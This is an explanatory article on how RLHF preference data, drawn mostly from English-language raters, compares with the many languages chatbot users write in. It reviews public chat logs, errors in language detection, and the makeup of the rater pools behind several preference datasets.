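# The language gap between chatbot users and the people who rate chatbot answers

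## How rater judgments shape a chatbot, and where language enters

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, which its developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. For part of this further training, paid or volunteer raters read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers of that kind. Records of these choices are called preference data, and the people who made them are called the rater pool. The general method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

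Most published preference data are in English. But by June 2026, over half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in another language, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Whether that gap matters depends on how training uses each rater's judgment.

### From text predictor to chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model holds a great deal of information but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model at this stage that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and, instead of answering, continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

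Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of that. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is a classic public account of this step and the ones after it. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. The SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts, and raters wrote the example answers themselves.

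OpenAI then collected comparisons from about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, since each answer is compared with every other. The comparison dataset covered 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. Where Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement between contractors, it was about 73%, so the signal is noisy even in English. The signal is also relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer may be wrong, as long as it is better than the others on the screen.

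From these pairs the developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It stands in for the raters during preference tuning, when the chatbot produces far more answers than 40 people could read. In the InstructGPT recipe the chatbot answered 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the chatbot towards the high scorers. The quantity that this training pushes up is, in its basic form,

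r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot now gives that answer, π_SFT(y | x) is the probability before preference tuning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. For a reward model trained on English comparisons, that text is English, and the model's accuracy in other languages needs to be checked.

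Once the chatbot is deployed, people use it for their own purposes, and their conversations (the user traffic) need not resemble anything the raters saw. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) point out in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that developers may have a specific audience in mind, but anyone anywhere can adopt an openly released model, and the big companies' services are available across much of the world. A little of the user traffic goes back into training, for instance through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

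Training recipes have grown since InstructGPT, which is more than four years old. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that Lambert uses as a worked example, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Some newer recipes train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one. The basic outline is still the same. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, as the product of pretraining followed by "substantial post-training". Post-training is the umbrella term for everything after pretraining.

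People still do some of the rating. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policy documents, reproduces a passage from the technical report on Claude Opus 4.8 in which Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its outside workers. The scale is now much larger. Roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so not all of the exchanges are comparisons.

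Developers also use LLM judges, which are language models prompted to compare answers in place of human raters. Of the four main chat models in Ryan and colleagues' study, only Llama 2 Chat was trained on human comparisons, while the other three were trained on GPT-4's judgments. Lambert writes that the balance between human and machine judgment is unknown for the newest commercial models. This limits what outsiders can conclude from published datasets.

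### What one comparison does to the reward model

Suppose a rater in Manila whose first language is Tagalog receives the English prompt "My flight was cancelled. How do I get my money back?" and two answers in English. She picks Answer A, which gives four short steps, over Answer B, which is longer and cites a United States refund rule.

To turn her choice into a change in the reward model, developers use a formula that goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

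loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

The prompt is x, the answer the rater picked is y_chosen, and the other answer is y_rejected. As before, r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ of the score difference can serve as the reward model's current estimate of the probability that a rater would choose y_chosen. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss a positive number that shrinks as that probability approaches 1. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset.

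If the reward model initially favors longer answers, it might score A at 0.5 and B at 1.5. The difference is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31. After some training, A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, so σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss has fallen to 0.31. (Equal scores would give 0.69.) A pair's influence on the scores is proportional to the probability that the model assigned to the wrong choice. That probability has dropped from 0.73 to 0.27, and pairs that the model already orders correctly soon have little influence.

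The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. A reward model could therefore score all answers to Tagalog prompts below all answers to English prompts and still be a good guide, provided it ranked the answers to each Tagalog prompt correctly. But if two answers to the same Tagalog prompt are in different languages, and the model gives one a few extra points just for being in English, preference tuning will favour the English reply.

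Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method, showed that when a chatbot is optimal under the penalised objective above, an answer's score equals β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π_ref is the model before preference tuning. The prompt term cancels in the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, so developers can replace r with the log ratio in the loss and train the chatbot directly on the pairs.

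Both routes learn from the same pairs, so choosing one over the other does not fill in missing languages. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) accordingly treat a DPO-trained chatbot as an implicit reward model in *M-REWARDBENCH* and test it alongside explicit reward models and LLM judges. They also note that developers train and evaluate reward models primarily in English.

### Four things that "English-dominant" can mean

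The loss has no variable for the rater, so once the Manila judgment is in the dataset, it counts exactly as much as the same choice made in Texas. Whether it is an "English" data point depends on whether one classifies it by the language of the text or by the rater's first language. The prompt and answers are in English, but the rater's first language is Tagalog.

The language of the prompts determines which requests the reward model is trained on, and the language of the answers determines what kinds of writing it learns to tell apart. A rater's first language affects what she notices, such as a slightly rude phrase or a sentence that no native speaker would write. Her country affects what she knows and expects. The rater in Manila may have marked answer B down because it included an American refund rule that was of no use to her, while a rater in Texas might have marked it up for the same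 sentence.

The prompt and the answers can also be in different languages. If the same rater sees a question in Tagalog and two replies in English, she can pick the clearer one, but the reward model can't learn from her choice that a Tagalog reply would have been better, because neither reply was in Tagalog. A dataset can therefore contain a respectable share of Tagalog prompts and no information about what makes a Tagalog reply good.

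InstructGPT's dataset was over 96% English. Ouyang and colleagues describe its raters as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, so the share of Americans among the raters was well below the share of English in the data. Raters were told to skip anything outside their expertise, but they sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in other languages. Those records count as non-English because of the prompt's language, even though the rater could not read it.

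How much a rater's identity matters is debatable. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the left-out raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. This small drop suggests that a reward model learns something more general than the quirks of a few individuals. But all five groups came from one pool, hired through the same two firms and working in English under one set of instructions, so the test provides little evidence about raters outside that pool. An LLM judge has no first language or country in the literal sense, but it does have whatever leanings it acquired in training.

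Labels on datasets need the same care, because two models described as "English" can have had very different amounts of training in other languages. The makers of Tülu 2, an earlier model in the Tülu series, meant to train it on English, but when Ryan and colleagues ran language-identification software over its SFT data, they found that 13.1% of the examples were in other languages, 51 languages in all. Many of these examples came from logs of conversations that people had shared online. UltraChat, the SFT dataset behind another chatbot, Zephyr, was 99.9% English.

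### What English comparisons leave open

The loss is averaged over the pairs in the dataset, so if every pair is in English, it does not rise when the reward model ranks two Swahili answers in the wrong order. Training still changes the model's Swahili scores, since the same parameters process all languages, but the data provides no way to check whether those scores improve. English comparisons also cannot include some distinctions, such as the choice Spanish speakers make between *tú* and *usted* depending on how formal they want to be. Lambert thinks preference tuning works largely on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify, and languages differ in these areas in ways that a translation may lose.

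A model tuned on English-only preference data may still know Swahili from pretraining or SFT. To get good behaviour in languages missing from the preference data, developers also rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour trained in one language carries over to languages absent from that training. If the model has learned in English to prefer clear steps to waffle, and it represents "clear steps" in much the same way in every language, it should show the same preference in other languages.

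InstructGPT was an early example of instruction-following carrying over to other languages. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, the untuned GPT-3 produced more writing prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate the effect and did not measure it. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. It had learned to follow those instructions more reliably than to answer in the user's language. Transfer can therefore be partial, and it may fail on questions that don't arise in English data, such as which language to reply in.

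A study by Ryan and colleagues suggests the same, though it looked at topics rather than languages. They had the reward model behind the chatbot Starling score answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. The reward model strongly preferred some countries, but the chatbot tuned with it showed almost none of these preferences and ranked countries much as its base model did. They infer that the reward signal does not steer a model on topics missing from the tuning prompts. Other explanations remain possible, because they studied finished models and did not vary the training. If the inference also holds for languages, a chatbot tuned only on English prompts could keep much of its untuned behaviour in other languages. Later experiments test transfer between languages directly.

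Transfer presumably depends on how much of a language the model has already been trained on. Researchers call a language high-resource if it has plenty of digital text and labelled data for training, as English and Chinese do, and low-resource if it has little. The number of speakers doesn't reliably indicate how much data a language has. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, but Ryan and colleagues found only 71 Bengali examples among the roughly 1.3 million in the Tülu SFT data. A language can also have millions of web pages for pretraining but almost no published comparisons.

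When the comparisons are all in English, nobody has trained the model on judgments of the answers it gives to users who write in other languages. This does not show that those users get worse answers. Researchers would need to measure how large the mismatch is between the languages of users and those of raters, and how it affects the answers.

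## Which languages people use with chatbots

The newest and most direct evidence on users' languages is OpenAI's June 2026 count, which covers ChatGPT's individual plans. English was in the minority, and the most common other languages were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. OpenAI has records of the whole service, while outside researchers mostly work from public logs, which are small and somewhat unrepresentative samples of chatbot use.

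OpenAI's figure counts people rather than messages. Each month, the company takes the adults who sent a message in the seven days before the month began and assigns each of them the language they used in the largest share of their messages. Someone who writes 40% of her messages in English, 35% in Hindi and 25% in Marathi counts as an English user, and the figure doesn't reflect her use of Hindi and Marathi.

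The split by messages could be quite different from the split by users. Suppose four people write in English and send 20 messages each in a week, while six people write in other languages and send five each. Then 60% of the users write in other languages, but they send only 27% of the messages. The real gap probably runs in the same direction. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and that user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. If newcomers write less, and more of them write in other languages, then English has a larger share of messages than of users, though how much larger is unknown.

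OpenAI also offers usage data for download, but the guide to its first release lists no breakdown by language. The release has 16 files, drawn from 100,000 sampled messages a month, with breakdowns by topic, country, age, type of plan and whether a first name is typically masculine or feminine. The charts in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, cover mostly the same categories and also omit language. They exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so they probably underrepresent business and technical use.

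In the June figures, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in share since July 2023 among languages with at least a million active users. All three started from a low base. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than a billion, so even a language with a million users can make up only about 0.1% of the total. In a public log, random variation can easily hide a share that small.

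### Four public logs

Researchers often use *WildChat* to estimate what share of chatbot conversations is in each language. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Users didn't need an account and reached the chatbots through two pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers host AI models and demos. Between April 9, 2023 and May 1, 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections).

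*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million conversations, collected from April to August 2023. The website they came from was also free and open to anyone without registration, but it served 25 models, most much less famous than ChatGPT. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side in the site's Chatbot Arena, where they voted for the better answer.

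ShareGPT is a smaller collection, of about 94,000 conversations that ChatGPT users chose to make public. Zhao and colleagues compared the languages in all three, counting by turn (one user message and the chatbot's reply):

| Language | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.94% | 78.00% | 92.35% |
| Chinese | 13.38% | 2.46% | 0.19% |
| Russian | 11.61% | 2.77% | 0.00% |
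| Spanish | 2.66% | 2.38% | 0.31% |
| French | 3.42% | 1.52% | 1.92% |
| German | 1.30% | 1.54% | 0.32% |
| Other | 14.69% | 11.34% | 4.91% |

The "other" row includes at least one widely used language, Portuguese. When Zheng and colleagues ranked the languages in their own data by number of conversations, Portuguese came second, ahead of Russian, Chinese and Spanish.

The most recent of the four is ShareChat. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for links that people had created to share their conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini or Claude. They found 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. English had 61.8% of them and Japanese 18.0%, and no other language reached 3%. Yan and colleagues call this distribution more balanced than that of earlier datasets. ShareChat covers more languages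 (95 by their count), but English and Japanese make up about four-fifths of the conversations, and English has a larger share than in WildChat.

### Why the English share runs from 53% to 92%

Much of the difference comes from who had a reason to use each service. When Zhao and colleagues were collecting WildChat, OpenAI offered ChatGPT in Spain and Brazil but not in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong. WildChat's free page required no sign-up, so it was an obvious way around the restriction. Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong account for 30% of WildChat's users by IP address.

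This makes WildChat misleading about languages other than English. Its overall split is 53% English, while OpenAI puts people using other languages at "over half". Those figures are not far apart, given that they count different things. But Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the leading languages after English on ChatGPT, and all three are minor in WildChat. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) lists Spanish at 2.3%, Portuguese at 2.0% and Arabic at 0.5% of some 181,000 WildChat conversations.

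LMSYS-Chat-1M had a different group of users. Its conversations came from a site for trying out and ranking 25 language models, which appeals mainly to people who already follow AI. In mid-2023, many of those models were weak even in English. When Zheng and colleagues grouped 100,000 English conversations by subject, most of the questions were about coding and software. They also found groups of near-identical prompts that someone had probably submitted in bulk with a script. Such a script can add thousands of conversations to one language's total without any increase in the number of users.

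Shared conversations are also filtered by what people think is worth showing to others, and ShareChat includes only those whose links were saved in the Internet Archive. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection but don't explain the 18% share for Japanese. It could reflect how Japanese users share links, or how the archive collects them, as much as how often people use chatbots in Japanese. In WildChat, only 1.94% of IP addresses were in Japan. ShareGPT's 0.00% share for Russian is unlikely to be chance in a collection of 94,000 conversations, and it suggests that somebody removed non-English text before researchers received the data.

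A language's share also depends on whether one counts turns, conversations or users. A 30-turn conversation in Chinese counts 30 times in a tally by turn, once in a tally by conversation, and perhaps not at all in a tally by user, if the user usually writes in English. In the WildChat table from *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, English accounts for about 69% of conversations, while Zhao and colleagues report that it accounts for 53% of turns. Some of this 16-point difference may come from how the sample was drawn rather than from the unit of counting.

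The mismatch with training data appears larger or smaller depending on which dataset represents user traffic. The coverage ratio measures this mismatch by dividing a language's share of the training data by its share of user traffic, so 1 means proportional coverage. English made up over 96% of InstructGPT's training data, which leaves at most 4% for all other languages. Other languages had 7.65% of turns in ShareGPT, which gives non-English text a coverage ratio of at most 0.52. They had 47.06% in WildChat, which lowers the maximum to 0.09, about a sixth as high. WildChat is probably better for measuring the overall split between English and other languages, since it comes closer to OpenAI's own count, but it is a poor basis for calculating a ratio for Arabic or Portuguese.

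### Errors in detecting the language

These projects used software to guess what language users were writing in, rather than asking them, and the choice of software and settings changes the results. Zheng and colleagues used Polyglot and found 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues used lingua-py, counted only languages that appeared in more than 100 user prompts, and found 65 in the same dataset.

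In a dataset of this size, the cut-off of 100 prompts offers little protection against false detections. WildChat has about 1.4 million English turns. If a detector mistook one in 10,000 of them for Yoruba, a language of West Africa, it would count 140 "Yoruba" turns, enough to add Yoruba to the list even if no one had written in it. Errors like this barely change the figure for English, but they can outnumber the real examples of a small language.

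Some published figures look like language-detection errors. The table in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* lists 1,239 conversations in Latin and 863 in Arabic, though it is very unlikely that more people chat in Latin. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) covers the 37,845 conversations from Australian IP addresses in an enlarged WildChat that runs to July 2025. Yoruba came sixth, with 3.1% of the conversations, or nearly 1,200. Ma and colleagues treat this as a sign of Australia's linguistic diversity. A detection error seems at least as likely, although a few very active Yoruba speakers could also produce that number.

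Short messages often cause language detection errors. Detectors generally rely on letter patterns and typical words, and a message such as "ok", a person's name or a line of code contains few clues. Pasted text causes a different problem in long messages. A one-line request in Turkish for a summary, followed by three pages of an English report, is almost entirely English. The average user message in WildChat's first release was about 296 tokens long, more than four times the average in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and Yan and colleagues give an average of almost 2,000 for the enlarged version. Few people type that much by hand, so pasted text may inflate the English share, though none of these studies measures by how much.

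Multilingual people also switch languages within a conversation. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied this in Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole every day. The Creole is called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba, and its spelling rules differ between the islands. Forty-two university students each had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.5 for some students and Llama 4 Maverick for the rest. The students often changed language from one message to the next but rarely mixed languages within a message.

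Their messages averaged between 6 and 11 words, depending on the conversation and the model, which gives a language detector little text to analyze. One popular tool, langid.py, does not cover Papiamentu, so it would have labeled every Papiamentu message as another language. GlotLID, a newer tool that covers more than 1,600 languages, has a label for the Creole but cannot directly report that a message contains two languages. Bush and colleagues instead had a language model label each message and then corrected the labels by hand. Many messages were too short to show which island's spelling the writer used, so the researchers merged the two varieties into one category.

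A correct language label can also mislead. One student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and pastechi, a local pastry. The chatbot replied in Spanish, and the student answered in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" A count of messages by language records the last message as English, even though the student was asking for a reply in Papiamentu.

### Why country cannot stand in for language

Because language data are scarce, it is tempting to use countries instead. Zhao and colleagues give the locations of WildChat's users by IP address:

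| Location | Share of users |
|---|---|
| United States | 21.60% |
| Russia | 15.55% |
| China | 10.02% |
| Hong Kong | 4.62% |
| UK | 3.79% |
| Germany | 3.58% |
| France | 3.42% |
| Japan | 1.94% |
| Canada | 1.89% |

Countries' shares of IP addresses roughly match their languages' shares of turns for Russian and Chinese, but are far below for English. The United States, the UK and Canada together have 27% of the IP addresses, while English has 53% of the turns. Other English-speaking countries can fill only part of that gap, because none has a large enough share to make the list. Much of WildChat's English must therefore come from people outside English-speaking countries, or from a minority of very active users. Germany has 3.58% of the addresses, but German has only 1.30% of the turns.

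The opposite error occurs in countries where English dominates. In the Australian conversations that Ma and colleagues studied, 60.7% were in English, 11.3% in Persian and 5.7% in Chinese, so treating them all as English would misclassify more than a third. The Persian share is far higher than Australia's population would suggest. A few heavy users could explain it, as could people in Iran connecting through an Australian server, since an IP address shows where a connection comes out, which is not always where the person is. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, also describes use by geography, but its country figures cannot be read as language shares either.

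In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, the broadest study of both country and language, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories and kept only people with at least five conversations. For each country, they compared the share of users who wrote mainly in English with the estimated share of the population who know English.

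In Europe and the Americas, the share of the population who know English was generally higher than the share of users who wrote mainly in English. This is to be expected, since many people who know English prefer to use their own language. In Africa, Asia and Oceania, users wrote mainly in English more often than the population's knowledge of English would predict. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

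Daepp and Slaughter suspect that how well models work in a language affects how much people use it with chatbots. They compared each language's use with how 15 models scored in that language on MMLU-ProX, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many languages. The average score was 64.6% for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% for five African languages. Languages that scored below about 65% were generally used less than a hundredth as much as English. Above that level, use rose with the score.

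That pattern fits the idea that people switch to English when a chatbot is bad at their own language. It could also simply reflect who the early users were. People with internet access, schooling and an interest in AI are more likely than their neighbours to know English, and the languages with high scores tend to be spoken in richer countries with more people online. The study is descriptive and can't separate the two explanations. It also includes as many users from small countries as from large ones, so its totals don't describe worldwide use. The models of 2024 were also much weaker in many languages than today's.

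If poor quality causes even part of the effect, user traffic understates how much people would like to use their own languages. Bush and colleagues' 2026 findings, with much newer models, are consistent with this. Their students most often named Papiamentu/o as the language they spoke with family and friends, Dutch as the language of university, and English as the language they used with AI. Some people may not show up in the traffic at all. Daepp and Slaughter cite earlier work that found adoption rates 20% lower in countries where low-resource languages predominate than those countries' demographics, wealth and internet access would predict. A dataset that matched current traffic, with a coverage ratio of 1 for every language, would therefore still carry over some of the existing imbalance.

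### Whether language communities ask for different things

There is good evidence that requests to chatbots vary from place to place, so judgments of English answers may miss subjects that speakers of other languages ask about. According to OpenAI, creating or analysing images and other media accounted for more than one in ten ChatGPT messages in Brazil and Colombia in the second quarter of 2026, against 7.8% worldwide. Daepp and Slaughter found that Copilot users in poorer countries tended to focus more on schoolwork (a rank correlation with income per person of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), while those in richer countries tended to focus more on leisure (a correlation of 0.69).

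These are differences between countries, and income or age alone could explain them. Countries can differ widely even when they share a main language. Ma and colleagues classified 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of several countries and found that 40.9% of those from the UK were related to work, compared with 51.0% from the United States and 53.0% from Canada. The figure for their full Australian sample was 61.1%. China's was 83.8%, but it would be rash to attribute that to the Chinese language when four mostly English-speaking countries differ by as much as 20 points.

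WildChat's users are also unusual in what they ask for. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that, among the least active users of each service, creative writing and editing made up 21.6% of conversations on WildChat and 3.5% on Bing Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot. The original papers on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M don't show how subjects differ by language, because both sorted only English conversations by subject.

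The Caribbean study comes closest to direct evidence because it followed the same people across two subjects. Bush and colleagues had each student talk to the chatbot first about university life and then about local food and culture. Papiamentu/o and Spanish together rose from 15% of messages in the first conversation to 24% in the second. The order was the same for everyone, so some students may have just grown more relaxed about switching languages. The chatbot also opened both conversations in English, which may have encouraged students to use it. The size of the shift is uncertain because there were only 42 students, but the researchers had predicted its direction before they collected the data. The result suggests that a log of mostly English messages is more likely to miss some subjects, such as local food and customs, even when the people who care about them already use the chatbot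 in English.

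## Who rates the answers, and in which languages

InstructGPT's raters were more international than you might expect from their English data. Ouyang and colleagues sent their contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi (about four people each), 17% were American, and seven other nationalities, from Albanian to Zimbabwean, made up 5% (one person) each. About half the team did not reply, so the makeup of the whole group could be different.

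The text reflects little of that variety. langid.py classified around 96% of the data as English, but Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or higher. They list 36 other languages in the data, including Esperanto and Tibetan. The list does not include Bengali or Tagalog, the languages one would expect from a team with so many Bangladeshis and Filipinos.

The main reason is that customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website wrote about 80% of the prompts in the comparison dataset. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The raters wrote the rest of the prompts, and they seem to have written those in English too.

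OpenAI's pool of raters may have become less American in a short time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from the company's earlier work on training models to summarise text, reports that the 21 raters who answered a similar survey were "more likely to be White and American".

Anthropic used a narrower pool of workers for its helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. It hired workers based in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and others through Upwork (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the helpfulness task, workers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. When Anthropic first reviewed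 its Mechanical Turk workers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data.

Zheng and colleagues list this dataset as having one language and 143 users. The 143 seems to be the number of workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey, 115 from the general pool and 28 from a select group given the high-priority tasks. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give 115 raters for the same dataset, which probably leaves out the select group, and put the non-English share of its comparisons at 0%. In Anthropic's survey, about 82% of the general workers and 68% of the select ones were White. The published results also cover age, gender and education, but not first language or country of birth, so outsiders can't tell how many raters were bilingual.

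### Many countries, one language

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought views from a much wider range of people. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that supplies paid volunteers for research. Their UK and US samples roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate studies, one per country, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample.

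Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The study collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

PRISM's participants all had to speak English, and Zhang and colleagues put the non-English share of its comparisons at 1%. Researchers can therefore learn from PRISM how Chileans judge an English answer about Chilean politics, but not what they want from an answer in Spanish. Wider recruitment did affect the subject matter somewhat. Kirk and colleagues found that participants' backgrounds were related to the topics they raised, although every topic attracted a mix of people.

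An English requirement also affects who takes part within each country. A Mexican who can argue about euthanasia in English has probably had more schooling than most Mexicans. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample skews White, Western and educated. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, 530 of the participants returned. They were born in 52 countries, but 54% were born in five: the UK, the United States, New Zealand, Australia and Canada.

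### NVIDIA's 13 languages

HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in March 2025, drew on a far larger pool of over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The conference slides by Wang and colleagues put the number of countries at more than 80. Three to five raters judged each of the 40,476 samples, which consist of a prompt and answers from two different models.

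Only 8,063 of the samples, or 19.9%, belong to the multilingual part. NVIDIA found raters for these through the translation company Translated and required them to be fluent in the sample's language. Scale AI supplied the raters for the other three parts, which cover general questions, science and programming. Under the guidelines, those raters had to skip any task that needed fluency in a language other than English.

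The number of countries raters live in is a poor guide to the languages they rate. In the general part of HelpSteer3-Preference, the largest of its four parts, 89% of raters were in the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The programming raters were much more international, with nearly a quarter in Egypt, the Palestinian territories, Jordan, Morocco or the United Arab Emirates, and another fifth in India. Yet the dataset has no Arabic or Hindi samples, and those raters were judging code and explanations in English.

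Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part. Korean, French and Spanish make up about 10% each, and Japanese, German, Russian, Portuguese and Italian between 5% and 7% each. Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian make up a little over 2% each, or about 170 samples for Indonesian. Wang and colleagues write that these proportions reflect the languages in ShareGPT, where they got the prompts. Chinese and Russian barely appeared in the copy of ShareGPT that Zhao and colleagues analysed, so the two teams presumably used different versions. In both cases, the mix depends on who chose to share ChatGPT conversations before April 2023, when that collection ended.

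The multilingual samples may also contribute less to training a reward model than their number suggests. Raters judged the two answers to be about equal more often in the multilingual part than in the other three, where they usually had a clear favourite. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the models' answers differed less. They left ties out when training their reward models, so the non-English share of the training pairs is probably below 19.9%.

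One strength of the dataset is that its ratings take into account the language of the reply, which English-only comparisons cannot do. The guidelines told multilingual raters to penalise an answer in the wrong language. For example, they suggested taking two points off a five-point score if a Chinese prompt got an English answer, and four points if it got a Japanese one. The smaller penalty for English rests on the assumption that the user is fluent in it. That may be true of many early ChatGPT users who shared their conversations, but it is a poor guess about people who write in Chinese because they don't know English.

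### Meta's five countries

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, is the only one of these collections in which most comparisons are not in English. Zhang and colleagues report 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with 66% in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. The raters came through a data-labelling platform, which paid them between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education, compared with £9 an hour for PRISM's participants. They chose the best of four answers, sometimes to Meta's prompts and sometimes to their own. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much raters disagree about the same answers.

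Zhang and colleagues argue that a more varied pool of raters achieves little if the answers they rate are all alike. With the polling company YouGov, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, in the local languages. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as more religious or more secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. The range of the models' answers covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

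Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could make models express a given value, such as tradition. They took PRISM's prompts with the original answers from 21 models, had GPT-4o pick whichever answer was closer to the value, and tuned two Llama models on the choices. The tuned models expressed the value hardly more than the originals did, with win rates close to chance. When the researchers instead used answers from a single model, which they had asked to write four responses with diverse values at once, the tuned models beat the originals roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

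GPT-4o made the choices in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the answers. It also graded the results, so success here means matching GPT-4o's idea of a traditional answer, which may differ from a human one. Still, the finding shows a limit to what recruiting raters can do, because raters in Lucknow who see four Hindi answers with the same outlook can't record that they wanted a different one. Meta used the more varied method to write most of the opening answers in Community Alignment.

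### Chatbot Arena, where users do the rating

In all these projects, researchers or their contractors chose the raters. On Chatbot Arena, visitors instead rate answers to their own prompts, and nobody hires, pays or screens them. In its original format, the site picks two models at random and hides their names until the visitor has voted. Zheng and colleagues report that the 2023 release of these votes contains 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users in 96 languages.

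This design has two advantages for languages other than English. The person judging a Portuguese answer is normally the one who asked the question in Portuguese, so they understand the language and know what the question was for. The votes also come from many people, at about 2.5 conversations per person.

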